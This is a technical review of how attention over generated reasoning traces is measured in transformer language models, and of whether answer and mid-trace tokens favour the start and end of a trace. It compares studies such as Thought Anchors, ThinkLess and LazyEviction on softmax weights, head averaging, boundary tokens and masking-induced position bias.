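# Positional patterns of attention over generated reasoning in transformer language models

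## How attention over a reasoning trace is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. The reasoning trace is the text the model generates between the question and the final answer. A special end-of-thinking token marks where the trace ends and the answer begins. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) collected 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model working on hard mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

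By the time a model begins its answer, it has generated thousands of tokens. Researchers usually study which of them it uses by looking at attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. Several studies find that later tokens attend more to the first and last parts of a reasoning trace than to its middle (the early-and-late pattern). How much this finding means depends on what each study measured, and the studies measured quite different things.

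### Attention weights, heads and layers

Current language models are mostly transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer keeps a vector for every token and revises it layer by layer. Inside each layer sit several attention heads, and each head computes three further vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The query token is the one doing the reading, and a key token is an earlier one that it may read. The head takes the dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j and divides it by the square root of d, the length of those vectors. This gives a score, s(i, j). A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

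w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

The weights are positive and sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds the weighted vectors, and passes the sum to the query token.

The sum in the denominator stops at i because the causal mask prevents each token from attending to later ones. Answer tokens can therefore attend to the trace, but not the reverse. The weights must also sum to 1, even when a head finds no relevant token. In that case the weight often goes to an attention sink, a token (typically the first) that receives much attention but carries little relevant content. Word order must be encoded separately, in many models through rotary position encoding (RoPE), which makes the match between query and key depend on their distance.

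The model that Bogdan and colleagues studied has 48 layers with 40 attention heads each, so every pair of tokens has 1,920 attention weights. Reporting the attention from the answer to step 12 as a single number requires choosing how to combine these weights.

Each layer adds its output to the token's existing vector through a residual connection. The vector therefore keeps information from its own token while gaining some from others, and by the upper layers it holds information from many positions.

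### The finding about long inputs

Interest in position goes back to a study of passages supplied to models, rather than reasoning they generated. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the passage with the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it answered 56.1% correctly, more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. The plot of accuracy against position is U-shaped, with primacy (a preference for the earliest positions) on one side and recency (a preference for the latest) on the other.

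Even for accuracy, the U shape depends on the model and the input length. Claude-1.3 stayed between 55.9% and 60.1% on the same test. Among the Llama-2 models, the 7-billion-parameter version showed only a recency advantage, while the 13- and 70-billion versions showed both arms of the U. *HELMET* (2024), a later evaluation with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, placed the needed fact at six depths and found that models generally did best with the most recent text. On long inputs, they often did better when the fact was in the middle than at the start.

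The early-and-late pattern may turn out to be related to the one Liu and colleagues found, but they measured how often the answer was right, not attention weights. They also supplied the passages themselves, so they could hold the content fixed and change only its position. This can't be done with a reasoning trace, at least not without intervention. In the traces that Bogdan and colleagues labelled, sentences setting up the problem typically came at the beginning and statements of the final answer mostly toward the end. Heavy attention to either end could therefore reflect the position or the content that tends to appear there.

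### Which token does the reading

Three studies of reasoning traces use different query tokens to measure attention. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, use the answer tokens and average attention over them, in small models distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its output). Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, use only the end-of-thinking token. To measure attention before the trace is finished, every 200 tokens they insert a short instruction to stop and summarise, ending in that token, and remove the instruction after recording the token's attention weights. Bogdan and colleagues use later sentences of the trace itself as queries.

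Measuring attention from answer tokens is different from measuring attention from sentences within the trace. An answer token often restates a solution that the trace has already reached, whereas a sentence in mid-trace is still building on earlier ones. A model could easily show the early-and-late pattern for one kind of query and not for the other.

It also matters whether a study measures attention to a token or attention from it. Zhang and colleagues found that answer tokens hardly attend to the end-of-thinking token, which they interpret as a structural marker. Choi and colleagues found the same token informative, but their result concerns attention from it, so the two findings don't conflict.

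Which text counts as recent also depends on the position of the query. The most recent text is the end of the trace for the end-of-thinking token, but the middle for a sentence halfway through. If every later sentence counts as a query, a simple preference for nearby text is spread along the whole trace. Bogdan and colleagues address this by counting only pairs of sentences at least four apart, which is sensible for finding long-range links but removes much of the recency effect that a study might want to measure.

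Averaging the attention a token receives from later tokens also introduces an artefact, because early tokens score higher even when a head spreads attention evenly. Suppose each token in a four-token sequence attends equally to itself and every earlier token. The second token gives the first a weight of 1/2, the third gives it 1/3 and the fourth gives it 1/4, for an average of 0.36. The third token receives attention only from the fourth, so its average is 0.25. Bogdan and colleagues average in much this way, and they acknowledge that a sentence's position in the trace confounds their analysis of receiver heads, the heads that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences.

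### Which heads and layers go into the average

Vaswani and colleagues gave the transformer several attention heads because a single head has to average over the different things it might attend to. A researcher who averages attention over all heads loses the distinctions that separate heads preserve.

Zhang and colleagues describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had to simplify an expression and put it in the form Ar² + Br + C. The model dropped the constant term, −24, after writing in its trace, without any grounds, that "C is 0". Averaged over all heads, attention around that statement went mostly to nearby words, which does not explain the error. But one head in the seventeenth layer attended to an earlier remark that the r³ term was zero and could be ignored, giving it roughly five times the attention it had in the average. The model had apparently carried the zero over from the r³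 coefficient to C.

This is one case, and the model has so many heads that some head will attend strongly to almost any phrase. Evidence from a single head is weak unless the rule for choosing the head is independent of the result. This head met that condition because it came from a group that stood out for how strongly answer tokens attended to the trace as a whole.

Even that ranking can mislead. In the same study's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a head in the first layer also gave the trace a large share of attention, but it was spreading its weight almost evenly over preceding punctuation and prepositions, most of which are in the trace. This was less of a problem in the middle layers. Restricting an analysis to some layers is therefore defensible, but a pattern found in the middle layers may not hold in the early ones, and a figure for the whole model combines the two.

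### Sums, averages and length

The problem with that first-layer head is general: total attention and attention per token can rank segments differently. Suppose a 100-token question receives a total weight of 0.1 and a 1,000-token trace receives 0.5. The trace gets five times as much attention in total, but the average question token gets twice as much as the average trace token (0.001 versus 0.0005).

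Zhang and colleagues sum attention weights over tokens. They report fairly low attention to the question and instructions, and suggest this may be partly because the questions in their mathematics dataset are short. Choi and colleagues instead score each step in a given layer by its mean attention weight over all its tokens and all heads.

The choice between summing attention and dividing it by length can decide whether the early-and-late pattern appears. If the opening is the first tenth of a trace, the ending is the last tenth, and the middle is everything between, then perfectly even attention gives the middle 80% of the total. A summed measure will therefore rank the middle highest unless the preference for the ends is very strong. Dividing by length is fairer, but it can understate the importance of a long step. If one number draws all the attention in a 50-token step, that step scores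 a fifth of what a 10-token step with the same total would, even though the number may be the only part of the step that matters.

### Before or after softmax

Softmax makes each token's attention weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens. If 1,000 tokens have the same score, each has a weight of 0.001. Adding another 1,000 tokens with that score halves each weight, even though the original tokens' scores haven't changed. The weights on a given reasoning step therefore tend to shrink as the trace grows.

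Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, wanted to know whether distance weakens the link between an answer and an earlier insight, and this shrinkage would have spoiled the comparison. So they use the scores before softmax. For an insight covering the set of tokens c, the measure in each layer is

mean over heads of [ (1/|c|) × sum over tokens t in c of q(answer) · k(t) / √d ]

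where |c| is the number of tokens in the insight. This removes the effect of context length. It also removes the competition between tokens, and competition is what decides how much of each value vector the head passes on. Adding the same amount to every score leaves all the weights exactly as they were. If the score of an insight falls while the scores of its rivals fall equally, the model reads it as much as before. Percentages are awkward here too, since the zero point of a score is arbitrary: what counts is the difference between two scores, and a difference of 1 makes one weight about 2.7 times the other. A fall in the raw score is evidence of a weaker match. It takes the other scores as well to say how much attention the insight lost.

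### The attention centroid

The attention centroid summarises a token's attention over the reasoning trace as a single position. It is the sum of each position multiplied by its attention weight, where position runs from 0 at the start of the trace to 1 at the end. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the centroid to track where in the trace answer tokens attend as the answer proceeds. The paper first rescales the weights on the trace to sum to 1, so the centroid doesn't depend on how much attention the trace receives. An answer token that places 5% of its attention on the trace has the same centroid as one that places 60% there, if both distribute it in the same way.

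A trace divided into four equal segments, with midpoints at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, illustrates the uses and limits of the centroid.

| Attention weights on the four segments | Centroid |
|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.275 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.725 |

The top row is the early-and-late pattern and the row below it is the exact reverse, but both have a centroid of 0.5, so a centroid near the middle is no evidence that a model attends to the middle. The standard deviation around the centroid does distinguish the two patterns, at 0.34 for the top row and 0.20 for its reverse.

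The lower two rows show a different problem. Suppose they are the weights of two answer tokens, one attending mainly to the opening of the trace and the other mainly to its end. Their average is 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, which is the early-and-late pattern again, although each token concentrates on one place. An averaged curve with two humps could come from tokens that each attend to both ends, or from an answer whose first tokens attend to the opening and whose last tokens attend to the end. These behaviours probably need different explanations, and telling them apart requires the weights for each token. Averaging over heads or over problems can produce the same misleading pattern.

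### Whether attention explains an output

Settling all these choices still leaves open whether the answer depends on a step that receives a lot of attention. Researchers argued over a version of this question in 2019, mostly about older networks.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions and apply a single layer of attention before making a prediction. They compared the attention on each word with two other measures of its importance, the gradient (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input) and the change in output when the word was left out. The rank correlation between attention and the gradient was about 0.37 on film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of sorting newsgroup posts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also easily found alternative attention weights that left the prediction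 practically the same. In one negative review, the trained model attended to "waste", and moving the attention to "was" barely changed the prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the second experiment was weak evidence. Its alternative weights came from random shuffling or an automated search, run separately for each text with the rest of the network frozen, so no trained model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, but the resulting weights differed less from the originals than those in the earlier experiment. They also used each set of weights to guide a simpler network that sees every word in isolation. The original weights helped much more than the newly trained ones on three of four datasets and about equally on the fourth, so the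 original model's attention had captured real information about the words. They argue that attention can offer *an* explanation without being the only one, and that much depends on whether one wants a plausible account of a prediction or a faithful one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter say in their reply that they found the earlier paper's evidence of weak correlations convincing. This evidence is also the part of the paper most relevant to transformers. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple one that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. A likely reason is that in a recurrent network the vector at "waste" already contains information about neighbouring words, so attention to that position isn't quite attention to that word. Transformers mix information across positions in every layer, so the same caution should apply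 to them, presumably with more force.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that it is hard to justify using attention to identify which input tokens mattered when other methods are designed for exactly that purpose. The wider debate was never fully settled, and *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, describes it as unlikely to be resolved soon.

### Weight, influence and causal importance

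Studies of attention over reasoning traces need to distinguish three quantities. Attention weight is the share of one head's attention that a query token gives to a key token. Influence is how much an input position affects an output through all the layers combined, which researchers estimate with gradients or by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Causal importance is how much the answer changes when researchers remove a step, replace it or hide it from later tokens.

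A token's attention weight can differ from its influence because information can pass through intermediate tokens from one layer to the next. Suppose a summary sentence attends to an early calculation with weight 0.8 in one layer, and in the next layer the answer attends to the summary with weight 0.9 and to the calculation with weight 0. Ignoring residual connections, the product of the two weights is 0.72, so the calculation has a large influence on the answer even though the answer doesn't attend to it directly. A token can also receive a large weight but contribute almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

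Measuring causal importance requires an intervention because, as Zhang and colleagues write, "strong attention does not guarantee functional dependence". They test for dependence by activation patching, which copies internal vectors from a run on one question into a run on a slightly different one to see whether the second run then gives the first run's answer.

Bogdan and colleagues intervene in two other ways. In resampling, they generate 100 continuations that keep a given sentence and 100 in which the model writes a new sentence at that point, then compare the final answers, counting only replacements that differ in meaning. In attention suppression, they leave the text unchanged, block attention to one sentence in every layer and head, and record how the predictions for later tokens change. The two methods can disagree. After resampling, the model may produce the missing idea a few sentences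 later, so a step that the original answer relied on can look unnecessary. Suppression avoids this problem because the text is fixed, but it gives the model a kind of input that was absent from training, which may itself cause some of the measured change.

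## Where models attend in their own reasoning

Much of the published evidence on attention over reasoning traces comes from engineering papers about memory use. A transformer caches the keys and values of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with each token it generates. *ForesightKV* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cache of 4.5 gigabytes for a single 32,000-token sequence in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model. Cache eviction methods save memory by deleting the keys and values of some earlier tokens during generation, and many use attention weights to choose which tokens' entries to delete.

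Because the goal is to delete tokens, these papers mainly show that many tokens receive little attention. Where those tokens lie in the trace is secondary, and several of the papers show it only with a heatmap of one example. The models named as the source of attention maps are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematics problems.

### The end-of-thinking token

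Choi and colleagues measured attention from the end-of-thinking token in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model distilled from R1, using a subset of MATH-500 (a set of 500 competition problems). The token frequently attended to chunks of text that open the reasoning or summarise key conclusions. Choi and colleagues don't report how many problems they used, or which layers and heads the result comes from.

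This finding comes closest to the early-and-late pattern of all the findings on attention weight in this section. But Choi and colleagues describe the chunks by function rather than position. Although an opening is early by definition, a conclusion can come almost anywhere. For example, a model that solves the problem in the first third of its trace and spends the rest checking has stated its main conclusion early. So this finding, too, could reflect either position or content.

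They also found that redundant tokens tend to come in contiguous runs, so the token gives little attention to whole stretches of reasoning rather than to scattered words. The redundancy they describe includes repeated attempts to rethink the problem, with phrases like "Alternatively". Such detours can't come before the model has set up the problem, and they rarely come after the final conclusion. If the low-attention runs are mostly detours, attention should dip in the middle of the trace even without any preference for position.

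What the token attends to also depends on the text just before it. Choi and colleagues report that when they inserted the token without their usual instruction to stop and summarise, the importance scores became inaccurate and their eviction method deleted critical tokens. A summary naturally draws on the set-up and the conclusions, so the instruction may make scores from the inserted token favour these parts more than scores from a token that the model generates unprompted.

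### Answer tokens

Zhang and colleagues have the largest sample. For each of three distilled R1 models (Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen 1.5B), they took 100 responses to MATH-500 problems and 100 to WildBench, a collection of real user queries from many domains. They kept only responses that finished within 10,000 tokens, which excludes the longest traces, where neglect of the middle might be worst.

Each sequence had six segments: the first token of the context, the question with its instructions, the token that opens the reasoning trace, the trace itself, the end-of-thinking token, and the answer. Averaged over all layers and heads, a substantial share of the answer tokens' attention went to the trace, though less than went to the answer itself. The first token also received a noticeable share, as attention sinks do. The WildBench results were similar but varied more between responses.

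These shares measure attention to the trace as a whole. To see where in the trace it goes, Zhang and colleagues examined individual heads. In each model they picked the ten heads in which answer tokens attended most to the trace, and called them reasoning-focus heads. Most are in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in the Llama model, 14 to 22 in the larger Qwen model and 12 to 20 in the smaller one, counting from 0. Eight of the ten also ranked in the top ten on WildBench, so the group isn't specific to mathematics. Ten heads are only about 1% of the total in the Llama model, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

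Zhang and colleagues then plotted one reasoning-focus head per model on three problems each. Most of the nine maps show a diagonal line: the head attends to the beginning of the trace as the answer begins, and to later and later parts as the answer continues. One would expect this pattern if the answer restates a solution step by step and the head attends to each step as the model rewrites it.

The diagonal line often stops near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", which tends to mark where the model has reached a solution and starts to check it. Some maps show several parallel lines that begin and end near such words. Zhang and colleagues interpret these as alternative solutions or checks that the head attends to at the same time. Other lines continue past the first "wait", because models also use the word when they re-examine a step partway through a solution. The diagonal line also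 appears in a trace with no such words.

A forward sweep differs from the early-and-late pattern because attention also reaches the middle of the trace. Averaging over answer tokens would hide the sweep. If it moves at constant speed through the whole trace, every part gets the same average attention. If it stops at token 600 of a 1,000-token trace, the average is flat over the first 600 tokens and almost zero after them, which a study could easily report as primacy. The attention centroid that Chen and colleagues use would show the sweep as a steady rise.

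Nine maps can't show how common the sweep is, and Zhang and colleagues chose the heads as representative examples. It is also unclear how much of the sweep is copying. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and attend to what followed it, would produce a similar diagonal whenever an answer repeats the wording of the trace. The reasoning-focus heads barely overlap with the top ten induction heads in each model, which counts against this explanation. But the test for induction heads used short repeated sequences such as "one two three one two three", so a head that matches paraphrases could fail it.

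Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Thinking-Token Selection for Efficient Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models*, look at single tokens instead of segments. They score each token's importance in the trace by summing the attention it receives from all answer tokens, aggregated over every layer and head. In one trace of more than 12,000 tokens, only 21.1% of the tokens scored above the mean. They don't name the model that generated this trace, but they plot the same scores for twelve more traces, one from each of two models on each of six benchmarks. The two models are a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama and a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

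If the scores were spread symmetrically, about half the tokens would be above the mean, so 21.1% indicates that the distribution is skewed. Guo and colleagues conclude that most reasoning steps have only a marginal influence on the answer, but the percentage alone doesn't establish that. If the tokens above the mean averaged twice the mean, the remaining 79% would average 0.73 times the mean and make up 58% of the total score. Whether a model can do without those remaining tokens is a causal question, which Guo and colleagues test separately by deleting tokens.

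The percentage also doesn't show where the important tokens are, since it would be the same if they were all at the two ends of the trace or scattered evenly through it. Guo and colleagues report that the higher-scoring tokens include a larger proportion of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, while the low-scoring ones are mostly function words. Importance therefore varies from word to word within a sentence, and a curve of average attention against position smooths out this variation.

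The two studies appear to disagree about how much attention the question receives. Guo and colleagues found that its tokens had consistently high scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it received relatively little attention. This is probably because the questions are short, so they can receive high attention per token but little in total.

### The disagreement over boundary tokens

Findings conflict more sharply over the tokens that open and close a trace. In *ThinkLess*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) plotted attention at several layers of the same distilled Llama model that Zhang and colleagues used, on one problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Attention was spread broadly over the trace in early layers but shifted in deeper layers to the boundary tokens, particularly the end-of-thinking token. Li and colleagues attribute this to causal masking, which lets information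 from the reasoning move only forward. They argue that this information collects in the end-of-thinking token and that the answer tokens get it from there.

*SyncThink* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same shift, which is clearest at layer 29. This adds little independent evidence, because the two papers share three authors and their layer-by-layer heatmaps have the same caption, which names the same model and a single GSM8K sample. The caption also says that other models and datasets show similar behaviour, but gives no numbers.

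Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found minimal attention to both boundary tokens. However, they averaged over all layers, which may have hidden a shift in the deep ones.

Averaging over layers could have hidden a shift confined to a few of them. If answer tokens gave the end-of-thinking token half their attention in one of the model's 32 layers and none elsewhere, the average would be 1.6%, which one might well call minimal. If they did so in each of the last eight layers, the average would be 12.5%, which would be hard to miss. So averaging can reconcile the two findings if the shift is weak or confined to a layer or two, but not if deep layers in general attend mainly to this token. The layer-by-layer results of Zhang and colleagues can't show which is the case, because they cover the first token, the question, the trace and the answer, but not the boundary tokens.

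The difference between attention to one token and attention to a whole segment probably explains more. If the end-of-thinking token in some deep layer receives a weight of 0.05 and a 500-token trace receives 0.4 in total, the average trace token receives 0.0008, about a sixtieth of what the end-of-thinking token gets. A heatmap with one column per token would show a bright end-of-thinking column and a trace that looks empty, even though the trace as a whole receives eight times as much attention. *SyncThink* claims that deep layers give negligible attention to "individual reasoning tokens", which is compatible with a large total.

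The choice of answer tokens also affects the measured attention pattern. The end-of-thinking token immediately precedes the first answer token, so any head that favours nearby text will attend to it from there. Averaging over a long answer dilutes this effect, but it is prominent in a heatmap of a short answer.

The tasks also differ in how much the trace helps the model. *SyncThink* reports that the distilled Llama model answered 78.5% of GSM8K problems correctly with a full trace and 80.5% without one. Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on MATH-500, where it scored 94.1% with reasoning and 77.5% without, among problems where both kinds of run produced a complete and correctly formatted response. If a model can answer a grade-school problem just as well without a trace, its answer tokens have little need to attend to the trace when there is one.

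In *SyncThink*, Li and colleagues support their interpretation with a second measurement, saliency. They multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the model's loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the connection affects the output. On their GSM8K example, saliency was negligible for direct connections from the trace to the answer. The dominant route went from the trace to the end-of-thinking token and from there to the answer.

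The change in saliency with depth complicates this account. Saliency was highest in layers 1 and 2 and fell sharply on every route above layer 20. The heatmap that best shows attention concentrating on the end-of-thinking token is from layer 29, where, by this measure, changing the attention would barely affect the output. Li and colleagues take the decline to mean that the model has already collected the information by that depth. But heavy attention with little effect is also typical of an attention sink, and they describe the token as both a sink and an information bottleneck. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a sink carries little relevant content and a bottleneck carries nearly all of it.

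Averaging can't explain another conflict between findings about the middle layers. *SyncThink* places the main logical processing in layers 5 to 15, and most of the reasoning-focus heads in the same Llama model are in layers 8 to 16. If direct connections from the trace to the answer carry almost no information in those layers, these heads' attention to the trace serves no purpose. Activation patching by Zhang and colleagues suggests that it does serve one, though on a different and much simpler task.

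Two other results in *ThinkLess* are weaker evidence for the bottleneck than they seem. Li and colleagues inserted an end-of-thinking token after every 16 tokens of a trace from a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared the token's final-layer vectors at these positions. Vectors from neighbouring positions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction, so they inferred that each additional stretch of reasoning contributed little. But the vectors all represent the same token, just before the model starts to answer the same question, so they might be similar whatever the trace contained. Comparing them with vectors for the same token after an unrelated trace would show how much of the similarity depends on the reasoning.

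Li and colleagues save computation without eviction by inserting the end-of-thinking token straight after the token that opens the trace, so that the model writes no reasoning. The model still often answers correctly. The end-of-thinking token can't have collected information from text that was never written, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result appears to challenge their account. They suggest that the token has learned to stand for an internal reasoning process. A simpler explanation is that the model didn't need the trace for those questions.

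For now, the minimal attention that Zhang and colleagues report deserves more weight as a description of the average, since it comes from three models and 100 responses per dataset. Attention may still concentrate on the two boundary tokens in deep layers. If it does, a study that counts these tokens as part of the trace could find the early-and-late pattern even if no actual reasoning received extra attention, because the tokens are at the two ends of the trace.

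### Tokens generated during reasoning

Tokens in the middle of a trace attend strongly to recent text, and this preference is well documented. In *Less Is More*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which can take tens of thousands of tokens to solve. At chosen steps of the generation, they marked the 4,000 earlier tokens that received the most attention in each of the 32 heads of layer 4. In every head, these included the most recent stretch of text. This recency window stayed roughly the same length at steps 10,000, 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000, and the researchers saw similar windows on graduate-level science questions.

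A window of fixed length covers a smaller share of the trace as the trace grows. A 1,000-token window covers 10% of the trace at step 10,000 and 4% at step 25,000. Dividing every trace into ten equal parts would therefore make the peak at the recent end look narrower as traces grow, even though the preference for nearby text hadn't changed. The window also grew in proportion to the number of tokens that Yang and colleagues marked, which suggests that it has no natural length and that attention falls off gradually with distance. Layer 4 is an early layer, so its pattern may not hold in the middle layers where the reasoning-focus heads are.

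Recent text doesn't receive all of the attention. On one AIME problem, Yang and colleagues calculated how much of the total attention fell on a selection of 4,000 tokens, at lengths of up to 32,000. Selecting only the most recent tokens captured the least attention of any method they compared. The best method reserved a quarter of its places for recent tokens and filled the rest with earlier tokens that many heads attended to. A separate scheme that keeps the first few tokens of the context and the most recent ones captured less than 65%, so more than a third of the attention went to text in between. Because that text includes nearly all of the opening of the reasoning, the result shows that mid-trace tokens attend to distant text, but not whether they favour the opening.

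Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LazyEviction*, followed individual tokens over time and found that attention to the same token often fades and then returns. This pattern appeared in more than 80% of the attention maps they examined in the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In a worked example from MATH-500, the tokens that regained attention were conditions stated in the question and intermediate results that later steps used again.

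*LazyEviction* also measured the longest gap between two steps at which the attention a token received exceeded a threshold. Across several reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500, over 90% of tokens had a longest gap of more than one step. This is weaker evidence of recurrence than the percentage suggests, because a token meets the criterion by dropping below the threshold for a single step. The threshold is also low. The paper gives 0.0001 as an example, and a token that spread its attention evenly over 8,000 earlier tokens would give each one 0.000125.

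The gaps were mostly short. For the distilled Qwen model on MATH-500, where responses could reach 8,000 tokens, the longest gap was under 175 steps for 80% of tokens. But a gap counts only if the attention comes back, so a token that received attention throughout its first 200 steps and never again would have a very short longest gap. These figures therefore show that attention stops and resumes over short intervals, but not that most tokens keep receiving it until the end. The worked example is more persuasive evidence that attention returns to the start of a long problem, but it is only one trace.

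This flickering is compatible with the claim in *Less Is More* that the important tokens remain stable, because the two papers measure different things. A token can stay among the top 4,000 at widely spaced steps while its attention rises and falls in between. The recency window is stable only in length, because its contents change completely as the model generates more text.

The heatmaps in *ForesightKV* show how several of these behaviours can exist side by side. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-4B answer questions from a reasoning dataset, selected one representative response and plotted the attention of three heads. They distinguish three patterns:

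- Global tokens receive high attention from most later tokens, and appear as vertical lines on the map.
- Position-dependent tokens receive attention while they are close to the query and lose it as the text moves on.
- Semantic-dependent tokens receive attention in blocks. The query attends to the current block of reasoning and to earlier blocks on related matter, and the set of earlier blocks changes when the reasoning moves to a new block.

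Some semantic-dependent tokens lost their attention permanently after a certain point. Dong and colleagues also note that the patterns can occur together in a single head, which makes an average hard to interpret, even for one head and one query. For example, if a head gives 0.3 of its attention to a few global tokens near the start of the trace, 0.5 to the last 100 tokens, and 0.2 to everything else, any query late enough in the trace will show an early-and-late pattern, regardless of its content. But Dong and colleagues don't report where in the trace the global tokens are, and the pattern would disappear if they were in the middle. The same uncertainty applies to the vertical lines produced by receiver heads, and some of the global tokens may be attention sinks.

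Zhang and colleagues point out that, in the algebra problem where a distilled Qwen model wrongly wrote "C is 0", the reasoning-focus head that attended to the remark about the r³ term also attended to the correct constant, −24. They suggest that the error may come from the feedforward part of the layer, which processes each token's vector after attention.

Attention during reasoning may also vary with how well the reasoning is going. Choi and colleagues compared one trace that failed to answer its question with one that succeeded. Attention was much sparser in the failed trace, while tokens in the successful one attended more often to earlier text. With only two traces, length could explain the difference. The failed trace contained repeated attempts at rethinking, and if these made it longer, softmax alone would have lowered its average attention weights.

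### How general the early-and-late pattern is

The measurements differ so much in scope that it helps to set them side by side.

| Query token | Study | Model and task | Layers, heads and sample | Where attention goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-thinking token | Choi and colleagues | Distilled Qwen2.5-7B; MATH-500 | Layers, heads and number of problems not stated | Chunks that open the reasoning or state conclusions |
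| Answer tokens | Zhang and colleagues | Three distilled R1 models; MATH-500 and WildBench | All layers and heads; 100 responses per model and dataset | Substantial attention to the trace, little to its boundary tokens |
| Answer tokens | Zhang and colleagues | The same models; MATH-500 | One reasoning-focus head per model; three problems each | Forward sweep |
| Answer tokens | Guo and colleagues | Model not named | All layers and heads; one trace | A minority of tokens, position not reported |
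| Answer tokens | *ThinkLess* and *SyncThink* | Distilled Llama-3.1-8B; GSM8K | Separate layers; one problem | Broad in early layers, boundary tokens in deep ones |
| Tokens in the trace | Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B; AIME and science questions | Layer 4, all heads; individual problems | Recency window, plus distant tokens shared by many heads |
| Tokens in the trace | *LazyEviction* | Distilled Llama and Qwen models; GSM8K and MATH-500 | Maps from different heads; number of problems not stated | Attention that fades and returns |
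| Tokens in the trace | Dong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B; reasoning questions | Three heads; one response | Global, local and content-related patterns together |

These results are not enough to support the early-and-late pattern as a general description of how reasoning models attend to their traces. Only the end-of-thinking token shows something like it, in one distilled model. None of the results shows attention to recent tokens alone. Tokens within the trace come closest, but they also attend to selected earlier text. The forward sweep appears only in the attention of answer tokens, and in only a few heads.

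The early-and-late pattern may still describe only the moment when the answer begins. At that point, the reasoning-focus heads attend to the start of the trace, and heads that favour nearby text attend to its end. Averaging the two groups would produce an early-and-late pattern even though neither group has one. A few sentences into the answer, the reasoning-focus heads have moved to the middle of the trace and the end of the trace is farther away, so the pattern should weaken. The end-of-thinking token comes immediately before the first answer token, so its attention to openings and conclusions may be the earliest instance of the same behaviour. Plotting attention against position separately for each head and each answer token, beginning with the end-of-thinking token, would test this explanation.

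## The view that causal masking and residual connections produce the pattern

A transformer may favour both ends of its input even before training. Causal masking gives early tokens more paths to affect later ones, and residual connections preserve the last token's own signal. If these two effects are strong enough, they can explain the early-and-late pattern without appealing to the content of a reasoning trace or the model's training.

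The argument concerns influence on the last token rather than attention weight. Its proponents usually estimate this influence by multiplying attention matrices, a method called attention rollout.

### How masking favours early tokens

In the four-token example, each token attends equally to itself and to every earlier token. After one layer, each of the four tokens makes up a quarter of the last token's vector, so no position has an advantage.

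The advantage appears in the second layer, because the vectors that the last token now attends to are already mixtures. The first token makes up all of its own vector, half of the second token's, a third of the third's and a quarter of the last's. The last token averages all four, so the first token's share becomes

1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 0.52

The second token is missing from the first vector, so its share is only 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 0.27. The third token's share is 0.15 and the last token's is 0.06.

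Counting routes gives the same ranking. Information from the first token can reach the last token directly in either layer, or through the second or third token, which makes four routes. The second token has three routes, the third has two and the last has one. Each further layer adds routes, and the earliest tokens gain the most.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this result for transformers without residual connections. Their proof doesn't require uniform attention. As long as the weights that produce queries, keys and values stay within certain bounds, softmax gives every permitted token at least some minimum attention. Every layer therefore shifts a little more influence to the first token, which attends only to itself and so never loses any. As the number of layers grows, the first token's share of the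 influence approaches 1. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this process but doesn't stop it.

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks on a retrieval task. Each input contained eight labeled items followed by a query item, and the network had to give the label of the matching item. During training, the match was equally likely to be at any position. To test for a positional preference, they put identical items at two positions and compared accuracy when the earlier label was correct with accuracy when the later one was. Adding layers strengthened the preference for the earlier position under every positional encoding they tried.

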